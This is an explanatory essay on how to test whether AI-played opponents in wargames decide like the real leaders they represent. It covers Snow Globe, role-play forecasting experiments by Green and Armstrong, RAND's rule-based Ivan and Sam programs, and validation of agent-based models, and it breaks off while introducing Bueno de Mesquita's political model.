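# How to tell whether an AI-played opponent behaves like the real actor it stands for

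## What does an AI-played opponent stand in for, and what would make it valid?

An AI-played opponent is an AI system that makes an adversary's decisions in a game, simulation or test. Most recent ones run on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt. Armed forces and researchers use them mainly in wargames, exercises in which players make decisions for the sides in a conflict and see the consequences. The target actor is the real leader, government or institution that the AI stands for. A language model can write a convincing speech for almost any target actor, but this doesn't show that it would make the decisions that actor would make, which is much harder to test.

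The CIA already uses a chatbot similar to an AI-played opponent. It lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, and it took two years to develop, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report from January of that year. The agency's analysts compile profiles of leaders from spies' reports and public sources to predict what those leaders will do, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised it as an example of getting software into use in a "cheaper, faster fashion". The CIA disclosed little else. Nover notes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency did not name the underlying technology, say whether contractors took part or explain how it keeps the conversations secure. Neither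 article mentions any test of whether the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

### The parts of an AI-played opponent

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes how such a player works in Snow Globe, an open-source program from a laboratory of In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit investment fund that the CIA helped to found. Each player is a language model that receives the record of the game so far, a persona prompt (instructions on whom to play and what that actor wants) and a question, by default "What action or actions do you take in response?" The designer can give each side its own incomplete record, so that each lacks some of the other's information. Once both sides have written their moves, another language model acts as umpire and combines them into an account of what happens over the next month, or whatever period the game uses. This account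 is added to the record for the next turn. Adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" is enough to make the umpire invent events that no player ordered. A human can take over any of these roles.

Designers differ most over the form of the moves. Snow Globe accepts free text, while earlier games with language models offered menus. Hogan and Brennen cite two that allowed 7 and 27 types of move. Menus make moves easy to count and compare with human ones, but they exclude any move the designers did not think of.

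Designers also differ over what goes into the persona. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, an article in the CIA's journal, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) report modelling some personas on historical foreign leaders, using public sources such as Wikipedia for each leader's political leanings, style and decision-making habits. They linked other personas to curated sets of documents.

The persona affects how the model plays. Hogan and Brennen set up a crisis between two fictional countries and told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a "dove") or to put a national goal first even if that meant starting a war (a "hawk"). They ran each pairing 20 times, with one move per side. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen present this as a test of realism, but it is a modest one because the hawks' instructions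 permitted them to start a war, so the result mostly shows that the model followed instructions. The counts also depend on the umpire, which decided whether the two sides' plans amounted to war. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw frequencies.

A model may not even follow its persona. In later testing, Brennan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small open model, often leaned toward diplomatic negotiation when its persona called for something else. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. Both models are old, and the newest one mentioned in either Snow Globe publication is GPT-4o, which ran a game in April 2025.

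AI-played opponents are attractive for practical reasons. In an ordinary wargame, human experts play the adversary's side, known as the red team. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes that approach as resource-intensive, difficult to scale and constrained by the availability and biases of individual analysts. Traditional games also take so much labour to design and umpire that replaying them is impractical, according to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025). The lab is GenWar, which Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a large American defence laboratory, set up to build games with AI agents, some modelled on adversary leaders. Its staff say it could run hundreds of wargames in days. Benjamin Jensen, a wargaming researcher, supports the use of AI in games but told Defense News, whose correspondent wrote the Army Times article, that most commonly used models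 "haven't been sufficiently benchmarked against strategy and statecraft."

### Four things to match

"Behaves like the real actor" can mean at least four things. The opponent may talk like the actor, with the same vocabulary, grievances and style of argument. It may choose the action the actor would choose in a given situation. Over many runs, it may choose each action about as often as the actor would. And when the situation changes, its choices may change in the same direction and by about the same amount as the actor's.

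An invented case shows how one of these can hold without the other. A government repeatedly finds a rival's survey ship in disputed waters. When the ship comes alone, the government files a protest seven times in ten and sends patrol boats the other three. When the ship has a naval escort, the government protests three times in ten and sends patrol boats the other seven. Two AI-played opponents imitate this government, and both write statements that its own diplomats would take for genuine.

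| | Protests, ship alone (of 10) | Protests, ship with escort (of 10) | All protests (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Opponent A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Opponent B | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both opponents match the government's overall frequency exactly. Opponent A ignores the escort, so a planner who used Opponent A to decide whether to send an escort would conclude that escorts make no difference. Opponent B reacts to the escort, but it always picks the government's more likely action in each situation, so the planner would be unprepared for the patrol boats that meet three in ten unescorted ships.

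Scoring the opponents move by move favours the less faithful one. A perfect copy of the government, choosing independently and with the same odds, would match the government's actual move 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Opponent B would match it 70 percent of the time because it never chooses the rarer action. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) similarly argue that move accuracy, the standard score for chess programs that imitate people, penalises natural human variation and ignores consistency over the long run.

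### Face validity, predictive validity and robustness

Builders of simulations faced these problems long before language models. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, considers a model valid if it is accurate enough for its intended use, across the conditions in which people will use it, and says the builders should set the required accuracy before they start or very soon after. A model that is valid under one set of conditions may be invalid under another. It therefore makes little sense to call an AI-played opponent valid without saying for which decisions.

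Face validity means that the behaviour looks right to people who know the target actor. It is the most common kind of evidence, partly because nothing better is available. Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, observed that validating military models of human behaviour depended on expert judgement, and tested how good the judges were. They showed 182 infantry officers a simulation of soldiers fighting in a village, and told some of them that the soldiers were real. About 30 percent of the officers showed confirmation bias, giving overall verdicts that didn't match their own detailed marks. Another 16 percent figure was for anchoring, in which officers formed a first impression and then gave the same mark to more than nine in ten of the later items, even after watching a task that contradicted that impression.

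Language models make this method even less reliable, since they excel at producing fluent, plausible text. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) examined 35 papers that put language models inside agent-based models, simulations in which many separate agents interact to produce the result. In 22 of the 35, subjective judgement was the only primary form of validation, and at worst the researchers simply asked a language model how believable it was. Where researchers did compare the output with human data, the two were often much less alike than they had seemed. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) likewise calls for evidence beyond plausible interaction that agents, mechanisms and overall outcomes correspond to the intended target.

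Predictive validity is a stronger standard. It requires the AI opponent's behaviour to match decisions that the judges did not know beforehand and that were not in the model's training data. Language models are trained on a great deal of history, so a model can repeat a famous decision without inferring it from the circumstances that led to it.

Robustness means that the opponent's decisions stay the same when something changes that would not matter to the target actor, such as the phrasing of the prompt or the order of a menu. Robustness alone proves little, because an opponent can be consistently wrong. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, played a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players, whose underlying models they do not name, and France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game world. A historian might recognise the invasion,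 and it certainly did not depend on the wording of a prompt. But a player that always invades has not reproduced Napoleon's decision, because he chose to invade in particular circumstances.

### Playing well and playing like the actor

An opponent can also be good in the sense of being hard to beat, but this goal is different from being faithful and can conflict with it. Real governments misread signals and miss opportunities, so an opponent that never did either would be a poor guide to their behavior, though it might help find weaknesses in a plan. In the Army Times article, Kevin Mather, who heads the GenWar lab, said that "we won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions". The hope is that the decisions will be realistic enough to keep a game going and let the players try several strategies.

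Weakening a strong player does not necessarily make it realistic. Chess is a good place to check this, because programs have long outplayed people and the records of human games are enormous. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tried to predict the move a human would play rather than find the best one. It limited how far ahead Stockfish, then the computer world champion, could search, and compared the program's moves with those of people at various levels. The weakened versions were easier to beat, but they did not make the mistakes that people make, and the strongest version was the best at predicting even fairly weak players. Leela, a program trained by reinforcement learning, matched human moves more often, but each version did so about equally well at every level of skill, so none stood for a particular kind of player.

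### Three targets

Some actors are harder for an AI to represent faithfully than others. Ordinary people in general are the easiest, because researchers can put the same questions to thousands of them and compare the spread of answers with the model's. Professional experts, such as officers and diplomats, are fewer and more expensive, but they can still play the same game as the AI. The hardest actor to represent is a particular leader or government.

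Chess gives some idea of how hard that last step is. Maia is a chess program trained on the games of a whole population of human players. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports that training it further on one person's games made it significantly better at predicting that person's moves, and that the personalised models could be used to identify who had played a given set of moves. Six years later, Sogliuzzo and colleagues judged that existing human-like programs still captured populations at a given skill level but failed to reproduce particular historical champions. They adapted a newer version of Maia to individual champions and proposed a measure that can distinguish between players, and they describe the evidence as promising. All of this work relies on large numbers of recorded decisions, made under fixed rules with the whole board in view, and heads of government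 leave no comparable record.

Wargamers recognise the same gap. In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, Mather says it is hard for a language model to replicate human players who are trying to imitate an adversary, and "much harder" for it to replicate the adversary itself. An AI that replicated the human players perfectly would repeat every mistake in their picture of the adversary. Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney, who study wargaming at the research institute RAND, write in Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* that even an expert human team playing the adversary is not the real actor, and that using a machine adds further divergence. They see sound uses for AI where analysts can cross-check the results by other means, but think that using it to impersonate an adversary's decision-maker risks a "dangerous mirage of knowledge".

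### The missing test

The obvious test, giving the AI and the real actor the same situations and comparing their decisions, is not available when the actor is a foreign leader. No leader will agree to it, and one who did would have good reason to mislead. Sargent makes the general point that when nobody can run experiments on the real system, theories about it cannot be validated and remain proposals.

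The historical record can only partly replace an experiment, because the decisions of most interest are rare. Suppose a government has gone through ten comparable crises without using force. If the crises were independent and the odds of force were the same in each, that record is consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with any true rate of force from zero to about 26 percent. An AI-played opponent that attacks in 1 percent of runs would fit the record, and so would one that attacks in 20 percent. League and Dawson note that there are no data at all on decisions about nuclear war.

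Running the game more often does not help validate an AI-played opponent, because every run of a given model carries the same biases. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but inaccurate answer. Detecting the bias requires something outside the model to check against, and so far researchers have had to use substitutes for the target actor. In a 2025 wargame about the Arctic, Wolfe used expert judgement in place of actual Russian adversaries. League and Dawson propose, among other checks, comparing AI players with human ones. They expect this to show whether the AI plays like a human, and perhaps which of the two decides better in which scenarios, but they do not count it as validation of the AI's moves.

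## How well do human role-players predict what real parties decide?

Comparing AI players with human ones is of little use unless we know how often the humans make the same decision as the real party. Forecasting researchers have measured this with real disputes. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six: Dutch artists were occupying a museum to demand state support, an appliance maker wanted to sell through supermarkets, American football players wanted a larger share of their clubs' revenue, a steel company's managers disagreed over new plants, a drug company faced a call to withdraw one of its products, and nurses were on strike over pay. Green chose conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, and he kept the description and list of possible decisions for each one the same throughout.

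Green compared three ways of forecasting the decisions made in six conflicts. For unaided judgement, 290 people with no special knowledge read a description and picked the decision they thought most likely from a list. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, did the same by email. Another 933 people, mostly university students, acted out the conflicts in groups, and each group's decision counted as its forecast. Averaged over the six conflicts, unaided judgement was right 28 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the role-playing groups 64 percent. Picking at random would have been right 27 percent of the time.

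The 933 role-players provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each group produced only one forecast. They made 158 forecasts in all, 83 of them in the drug case. In that case the participants all played directors of the company, no one represented regulators or consumers, and the game theorists were slightly more accurate than the role-players (84 percent against 76). J. Scott Armstrong, the Wharton School researcher who had run those sessions, left the case out when he recalculated the averages. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) reports that without it the game theorists' average falls to 28 percent, about the same as chance, and the role-players' to 61 percent. The role-players' results for the remaining five conflicts come from 75 groups, with 352 students in total according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal.

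### One conflict from briefing to score

In early 1982 the National Football League players' union said it would demand 55 percent of the clubs' gross revenue for wages, bonuses, pensions and benefits. The existing contract ran until July. Armstrong based his description on press reports from before the negotiations began, and he published his own prediction of a strike well before it happened, so the case is a real test of predictive validity.

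In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) describes how he usually ran a session. Four people came for 80 minutes and formed two random pairs, in this case one representing the players and the other the owners. Each pair spent 20 minutes reading its role and the background and preparing its position. The pairs then met across a conference table and negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. Afterwards they separated, and each person recorded the decision or, if there was none, the one they thought they would have reached with more time.

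Green lists four possible outcomes: a long strike, with at least half of the regular-season games missed; a medium one, with less than half missed; a short one affecting only preseason games; and no strike. The players did strike, and by Green's account the strike lasted most of the regular season. He counted only "long strike" as correct, so a random pick had a 25 percent chance of being right. Six of the ten role-play groups were right, compared with 29 percent of the 17 game theorists. Eighty-eight percent of the game theorists expected a strike, but they split evenly over how long it would last.

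This score is uncertain. The league cut its season from sixteen games per team to nine, so strictly speaking each team lost fewer than half its games and "medium strike" fits better. Armstrong's account also differs from Green's. Armstrong mentions three options and says that 60 percent of the role-plays led to a strike, but he doesn't give its length. If he means a strike of any length, the game theorists were better than the role-players at predicting whether there would be one. Even if the score of six out of ten is right, it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, so the case for role-playing has to rest on the whole set of conflicts.

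### From six conflicts to eight

Several commentators, among them Erev, Roth and colleagues, suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, responded by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. These were an employee's dispute over her pay grade, a telephone company's attempt to buy a smaller one, and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. He dropped the drug case. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

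| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| Football pay | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Supermarket sales | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Steel plants | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Pay grade | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
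| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of distinct options, so it is 33 percent with three options and 17 percent with six. The role-players were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. The most common answer among the role-playing groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

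Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however. A forecaster who knew how similar disputes usually end could use that base rate to do better without simulating anything. The closest comparison is in Green's doctoral thesis. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003) reports that experts who drew on similar cases in a structured way were right 45 percent of the time, well above chance but below the role-players.

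Armstrong's earlier figures look even more favourable to role-playing. Over five conflicts, 56 percent of 143 role-play forecasts were right, against 16 percent of 172 opinions. But Green reused 119 of those 143 forecasts, so the two sets of results are far from independent. Armstrong calls the opinions "expert", but in most of these studies they came from ordinary participants who role-played a different conflict in the same session. The one case Green did not reuse was a contract negotiation between a journal's editors and its publisher. Armstrong, one of the negotiators, was confident of an agreement. The talks failed, as they had in 42 percent of the role-plays. Only 12 percent of the opinions had predicted failure.

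### Interaction and expertise

Specialists did hardly better than students when both worked alone. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, sent the eight conflicts to experts in relevant fields, such as industrial relations specialists for the labour disputes. The experts were right in 32 percent of 106 forecasts and the students in 29 percent of 169. Experts with more than five years' experience did slightly worse than those with less.

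Imagining the other side's point of view, as people are often advised to do, did not help much either. In *Role Thinking*, also by Green and Armstrong, forecasters thought about how each party would see the situation and then predicted its decision. Across nine conflicts, 27 Naval postgraduate students, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, were right 31 percent of the time, and 103 second-year students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance. Novices who acted out the same conflicts with one another were right 60 percent of the time.

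Armstrong had already checked whether role-players predict better only because they know more about the roles. He gave 48 pairs the role descriptions from the museum and supermarket conflicts and asked them to discuss the situation from the decision-makers' perspective before making a forecast. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of pairs who had no role information. He concluded that the role-players' advantage came from the interaction. In a negotiation, each move depends on the reply to the last one, and it is hard for one person to work through that sequence in their head.

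Discussion within one side can change decisions too. In a version of the drug case that Armstrong cites, 44 people each played a director who could not attend the board meeting and had to send in a vote, and 39 percent of them voted to take the drug off the market. When participants met as boards to decide, none of the boards did so.

These findings suggest that a player's resemblance to the real decision-maker may matter less than having someone to respond to, though the direct evidence on resemblance is thin. In the steel case, Green gave the leading roles in eight groups to students who volunteered that they were natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those groups predicted the decision correctly, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. Armstrong advises using people similar to the real parties if they are cheap to recruit. He also cites a 1977 review by Mandel,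 which found that political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices, but this does not show that either group decides as a head of government would.

The experiments also provide very little evidence about experts who interact. Green had only two such groups, in which people with experience as negotiators, managers or mediators played the nurses' dispute. Both ran out of time without an agreement and then correctly named the real outcome. Two groups are too few to show whether expertise improves accuracy once the players can respond to each other.

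It is also unsettled whether to tell players to do what they themselves would do in the role or what they believe the real person would do. Armstrong notes that these instructions can lead to substantially different outcomes, and recommends running some sessions with each and trusting the forecast less if the results differ. The same choice arises when writing a persona prompt.

### Objections and replies

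Armstrong acknowledges that researchers who pick past conflicts may favour surprising ones, which experts predict badly. To check for this, he compared the conflicts that unaided judges found easiest with those they found hardest. Role-playing reduced errors by about half in both groups (48 and 50 percent). Green made the same comparison with game theorists in 2005 and found reductions of 49 and 45 percent. A few surprising conflicts are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. The eight conflicts may still not represent conflicts in general, and Green concedes that he cannot show that they do.

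The evidence is weakest for conflicts between states, which matter most in wargaming. Only one of the eight conflicts, the Euphrates dispute, was a confrontation between states. Nine of the ten groups of student role-players predicted its outcome correctly, but so did six of the eight game theorists and about half of the unaided students, so it was a fairly easy case. It also ended peacefully, with Syria releasing more water, so none of the eight conflicts shows whether students playing a government would go to war when the real one did.

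Role-playing may also lose its advantage when many parties are involved. Armstrong describes the mock conventions at Washington and Lee University, where students play state delegations and other political groups to predict an American party's presidential nominee. From 1936, when polls became available for comparison, to 1984, the conventions and the polls were each right 8 times out of 12.

Another problem is that Green and Armstrong compiled most of the lists of options after the conflicts had ended. Green asked five people to rate each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. In three of the eight conflicts, most of the raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Scoring the forecasts by usefulness did not change the ranking. The role-players averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. Green and Armstrong also tested the wording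 of the question by asking some students how many of 100 similar conflicts would end in each way. These students were right 33 percent of the time, the same as students who picked a single outcome. Both checks still used lists, which make forecasting easier by ruling out unlisted decisions, so an AI player that writes its moves freely has a harder task.

One objection to Green's comparison with game theory is that few of the game theorists seem to have used it. Of the 558 he contacted, 21 sent forecasts and six others replied that game theory was inappropriate for these problems. Economics students who read the participants' explanations rated the use of game theory at 2.2 out of 10 on average. Green accepts that he tested game theorists' knowledge rather than formal models. Armstrong replies that the practical question is whether asking game theorists improves a forecast. This dispute matters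 little for judging AI players, because the role-players' lead over unaided students is as large as their lead over the game theorists.

A more serious weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from two researchers, Green and Armstrong, who worked closely together. In 2005 Green could find no other research that compared reasonable alternative methods on real conflicts. Armstrong had supplied four of the six conflicts in the 2002 study. With the journal editor's permission, he also told Green that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. He then published a defence of the paper alongside it, though he also called for a replication by someone who expected game theory to do better.

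### A target for AI players

With those reservations, the experiments give a rough target of 60 percent for how often an AI player should choose the real party's decision in disputes like these. Unaided readers choose it about 30 percent of the time, and an AI player that did no better would be no more useful than asking someone for an opinion.

Each conflict happened only once, so comparing predictions with the real decision can test whether role-players chose the same action, but not how often the real parties would choose it or how their choice would change with circumstances. Armstrong cites one study that compared frequencies, though for ordinary people rather than leaders. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 65 percent of participants followed every order to give what they believed were electric shocks. When 30 people role-played the experiment, 80 percent followed every order.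 Psychology students whom Milgram asked for a forecast expected 1 percent to do so.

The format of an AI role-play may matter as much as the choice of actor. Giving a model a persona prompt and asking what the leader will do resembles role thinking, which barely beat chance. Having two models negotiate over several rounds is closer to what Green's students did. The benefit of interaction may not carry over, because two copies of one model can make the same errors, whereas Green's groups consisted of different people.

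The conflicts Green used are an obvious test for a language model, but they risk temporal leakage, where the model uses knowledge from after the date of the decision. Green put the descriptions online, and his papers give most of the outcomes, so a model may recognise a disguised conflict that the students did not.

Specialists may also reject a simulation that turns out to be right. Green reports that executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of rival generators to predict how a new market would behave. They ignored the result because it was so far from what they believed. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

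## How were earlier computer models of leaders and societies validated?

Green could score his role-players because the outcomes of the disputes were known. Researchers at RAND had no such outcomes in the 1980s, when they built programs to make the top-level decisions for the Soviet Union and the United States in simulated wars. They called the Soviet versions Ivans and the American ones Sams. In *National and International Systems*, Bremer (1970) had already turned a computer-assisted game of international relations into a simulation with no human decision-makers.

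RAND wanted such programs for reasons like those now given for AI players. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, complained that there were too few specialists to play the Soviet side. They also wanted a reproducible opponent, so that they could expose an American team to a particular kind of behaviour. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, valued programmed players because their reasons would be explicit, so people could debate them.

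### How RAND built an Ivan

An analyst began by writing a short essay on the leader's outlook, strategy and temperament. The essay for "Ivan K" describes a somewhat aggressive and opportunistic Soviet leadership. This leadership would expand into Southwest Asia if it saw an opportunity, but it did not intend to start a war in Europe. It was strongly averse to nuclear war but willing to fight one it thought inevitable. "Sam 5" represented an American leadership that might use a few nuclear weapons to show resolve and would regard general nuclear fighting in Europe as a failure of its strategy.

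Next the analyst filled in a checklist of the leader's traits. *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents* (Kahan, Schwabe and Davis, 1985) lists traits such as appetite for risk, policy on nuclear weapons and readiness to revise an opinion of the opponent. Some traits also had a priority rating. If a leader's commitment to a region called for using nuclear weapons but its nuclear policy forbade them, the trait with the higher rating had more influence. The analyst then sketched decision trees and filled in a grid of 17 situations, from Soviet preparations for invading Iran to intercontinental nuclear war. The grid showed which escalations and de-escalations this leader was most likely to consider.

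The analyst wrote the program's if-then rules only after this. Under one simple rule, the program treated NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe. Other rules combined details such as casualties and the position of the front into broader judgements of how the war was going, how it was likely to go and how badly it might go wrong. The program used these judgements to choose a war plan, then tested the plan in a simulation of its own. This simulation used the program's current assumptions about the opponent, which could be mistaken. If the plan failed, the program tried the next one on a ranked list.

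The essay on Ivan K could serve as a persona prompt today. But RAND's analysts also had to write rules for how a leader with that outlook would decide in a given situation, so a critic who disagreed could point to a particular rule. A language model given the essay would produce the decision without such written rules, and nobody could inspect how it got there in the same way.

### Why there were several Ivans

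Davis and colleagues did not think anyone could supply proven rules for Soviet behaviour. There had been very few superpower crises and no superpower war, so in their view the field had specialists with varied opinions but no real experts. Building several versions of each leadership let them represent those opinions without forcing the specialists to agree on a best estimate.

Reviewers disagreed about Ivan K. One called it a "mealy-mouthed, middle-of-the-roadish Ivan" and thought it unlike any Soviet leadership that the United States would meet in a crisis. Others found it very realistic. Face validity could not settle whether Ivan K was realistic, because the reviewers held the same conflicting views that had gone into the different Ivans.

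Having several versions protects a planner against relying on one mistaken picture, but does not show how likely each one is to be right. A strategy that works against four Ivans out of five does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of success, and the real leadership may resemble none of them. The prototypes also had no random element, though the team planned to add one at the most critical decisions. Each Ivan would therefore always make the same choice in the same circumstances, like the opponent in the survey-ship example that never sent a patrol boat to an unescorted ship.

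### What counted as checking them

Davis and colleagues separated verification, which asks whether a program works as intended, from validation, which asks whether it has anything to do with the real world. They had four measures for validation:

- The models usually perform as well as experienced human teams running a wargame.
- They take into account the variables that people with high-level policy experience consider important.
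- Reviewers are comfortable with the way the models decide and find it reasonably realistic.
- Working with the models helps analysts to improve their arguments and find the assumptions on which they disagree.

By April 1986 they thought the prototypes had met all of these standards except the comparison with human teams. They based this on small discussion games and on government wargames they had watched, and described their conclusions as "inherently and unabashedly subjective". Rigorous experiments comparing the models' decisions with people's had not yet been done, and no applied study had used the models. The standards were reasonable for a tool that analysts could overrule, but an Ivan could have met all four and still decided differently from the Soviet leadership, because it was compared only with what Americans thought important or would have done themselves.

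Kahan and colleagues proposed two further checks. In one, a specialist would receive only the completed checklist and write a description of a leadership with those traits. Checking this description for serious mismatches with the original essay would show whether the checklist conveyed the analyst's picture of the leader, but not whether that picture was right. In the other, the analyst who had created an agent would watch it play a standard game and judge whether it behaved as intended, which is closer to verification than to validation. Kahan and colleagues did not claim that the agents could reliably predict decisions, even if the description of the leader was correct.

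The programs were eventually abandoned as practical tools because their rules had become too opaque for government users and military staff to interpret or control, according to a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith summarised in Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*. Davis and colleagues had made transparency a requirement and used a programming language that analysts with little training could read, but understanding each rule was evidently not enough to understand why a whole program acted as it did.

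### Two nuclear games of the 1950s

RAND had already seen how strongly a game's design can affect its players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares two Cold War games designed at RAND in the mid-1950s, one by mathematicians and the other by social scientists. People made the decisions in both, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about computer players. But the mathematicians wanted as little human judgement as possible during play. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described the participant as "something like an analogue computer" that receives stimuli and produces strategic decisions.

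The mathematicians reduced the world to quantities such as crop yields and military forces. A fixed table set the percentages of its capital, population and armed forces that a country lost in a hydrogen-bomb attack. Their players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and the player for the Middle East then occupied them both.

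The social scientists considered this unrealistic and designed a game with no set list of moves. Specialists played the governments, referees ruled out moves that a real government could not make, and a separate group introduced events beyond any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of important people. They ran the game four times in 1955 and 1956, and no player used a nuclear weapon. One of the researchers, W. P. Davison, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in the classroom became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

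Emery argues that realism made the players feel responsible for the consequences, while abstraction let the mathematicians' players ignore them. The evidence cannot establish that realism caused the difference, because the two games also differed in their players, rules and length, and there were only a few runs of each. Emery acknowledges that the mathematicians' players may not have taken the game seriously or may have been testing its limits.

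The social scientists also objected that the mathematicians had hidden judgement in their definitions of the variables rather than removing it from the game. The same can happen in any rule-based model, whether a person or a machine plays it, and modellers have developed a series of checks to find these hidden assumptions.

### Checking a model step by step

An invented example shows what each check can do. Sixteen governments are deciding whether to join sanctions against a neighbour. One joins in the first week, and the total rises to 2, 4, 8 and 16 over the next four weeks. A modeller suspects that governments copy one another and builds an agent-based model in which each government that has joined persuades one more every week.

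The modeller first verifies the model by running cases with known answers. With persuasion switched off, the total should stay at one, and it should not exceed 16 in any run. Skipping this step has had consequences. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* reports that researchers who tried to replicate agent-based models almost always failed, and that some of the field's findings came from software bugs.

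Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output fits the data. The model here has one parameter, the number of governments each member persuades per week, and a value of one fits the first three weeks. Adding parameters raises the risk that a model fits the data without being right, because a flexible enough model can fit almost anything.

The modeller then tests the model on data not used to fit it. With its parameter fitted to the first three weeks, the model correctly predicts totals of 8 and 16 for the last two. For an AI-played opponent, the equivalent is a test of predictive validity.

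A second modeller thinks the governments ignore one another and that each must wait for its own parliament. The parliamentary calendars, published before the dispute began, allow one government to join in the first week, one in the second, two in the third, four in the fourth and eight in the fifth. This model gives the same totals, and because its dates come from the calendars, it also passes the test on new data.

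| Governments that have joined by the end of | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real total | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Copying model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Calendar model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Copying model, first government kept out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calendar model, first government kept out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The choice of model matters when the target of the sanctions is deciding how to respond. If its diplomats can keep the first government out, the copying model predicts that the campaign will never start, while the calendar model predicts that 15 governments will join anyway. Both models fit the curve of totals perfectly, so the curve can't show which one is right.

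Comparing the models with several observed patterns at once can distinguish them. If governments copy one another, each should join soon after a government with which it has close contact. If they are waiting for parliament, they should join when it meets, regardless of what other governments have done. Records of who spoke to whom, and of what ministers said in private, would provide further tests. A wrong model can match one pattern by luck or because it was fitted to that pattern, but it is much less likely to match all of them.

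Finally, another team can rebuild the copying model from its published description. If the results differ, the original depended on something its author did not mention. If they agree, the result follows from the stated rules, but this would not show that the copying model is true, because both versions would contain the same mistake about why governments join.

An agent-based model can show that a set of rules is enough to produce an outcome, but other rules may produce it too. Thomas Schelling's well-known model from the early 1970s seemed to show that people's dislike of living among another group produces segregation. Critics reply that the model ignores structural racism and red-lining, in which lenders refuse mortgages in certain districts.

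Thorough checking also takes a lot of computing. Trying three values for each of ten parameters means testing 59,049 combinations, and a model with random elements needs many runs of each. Small differences in starting conditions can also change the results greatly.

A wargame's ending is a similar total, since it combines the effects of many decisions. If a simulated crisis ends peacefully, as the real one did, the AI-played opponent may have held back for the real leader's reasons, or it may have chosen badly while the other side or the umpire kept the peace. To tell which, someone has to compare the individual decisions with the record, then change the circumstances and see whether the decisions change as the real leader's would.

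### A political model with a score

Few models of political decisions have a published record of accuracy. One of the best known is by the American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. Specialists estimate what each interested person or group wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares about the issue. The model then works out who would put pressure on whom and predicts what they will settle on, without imitating how a leader thinks or talks.

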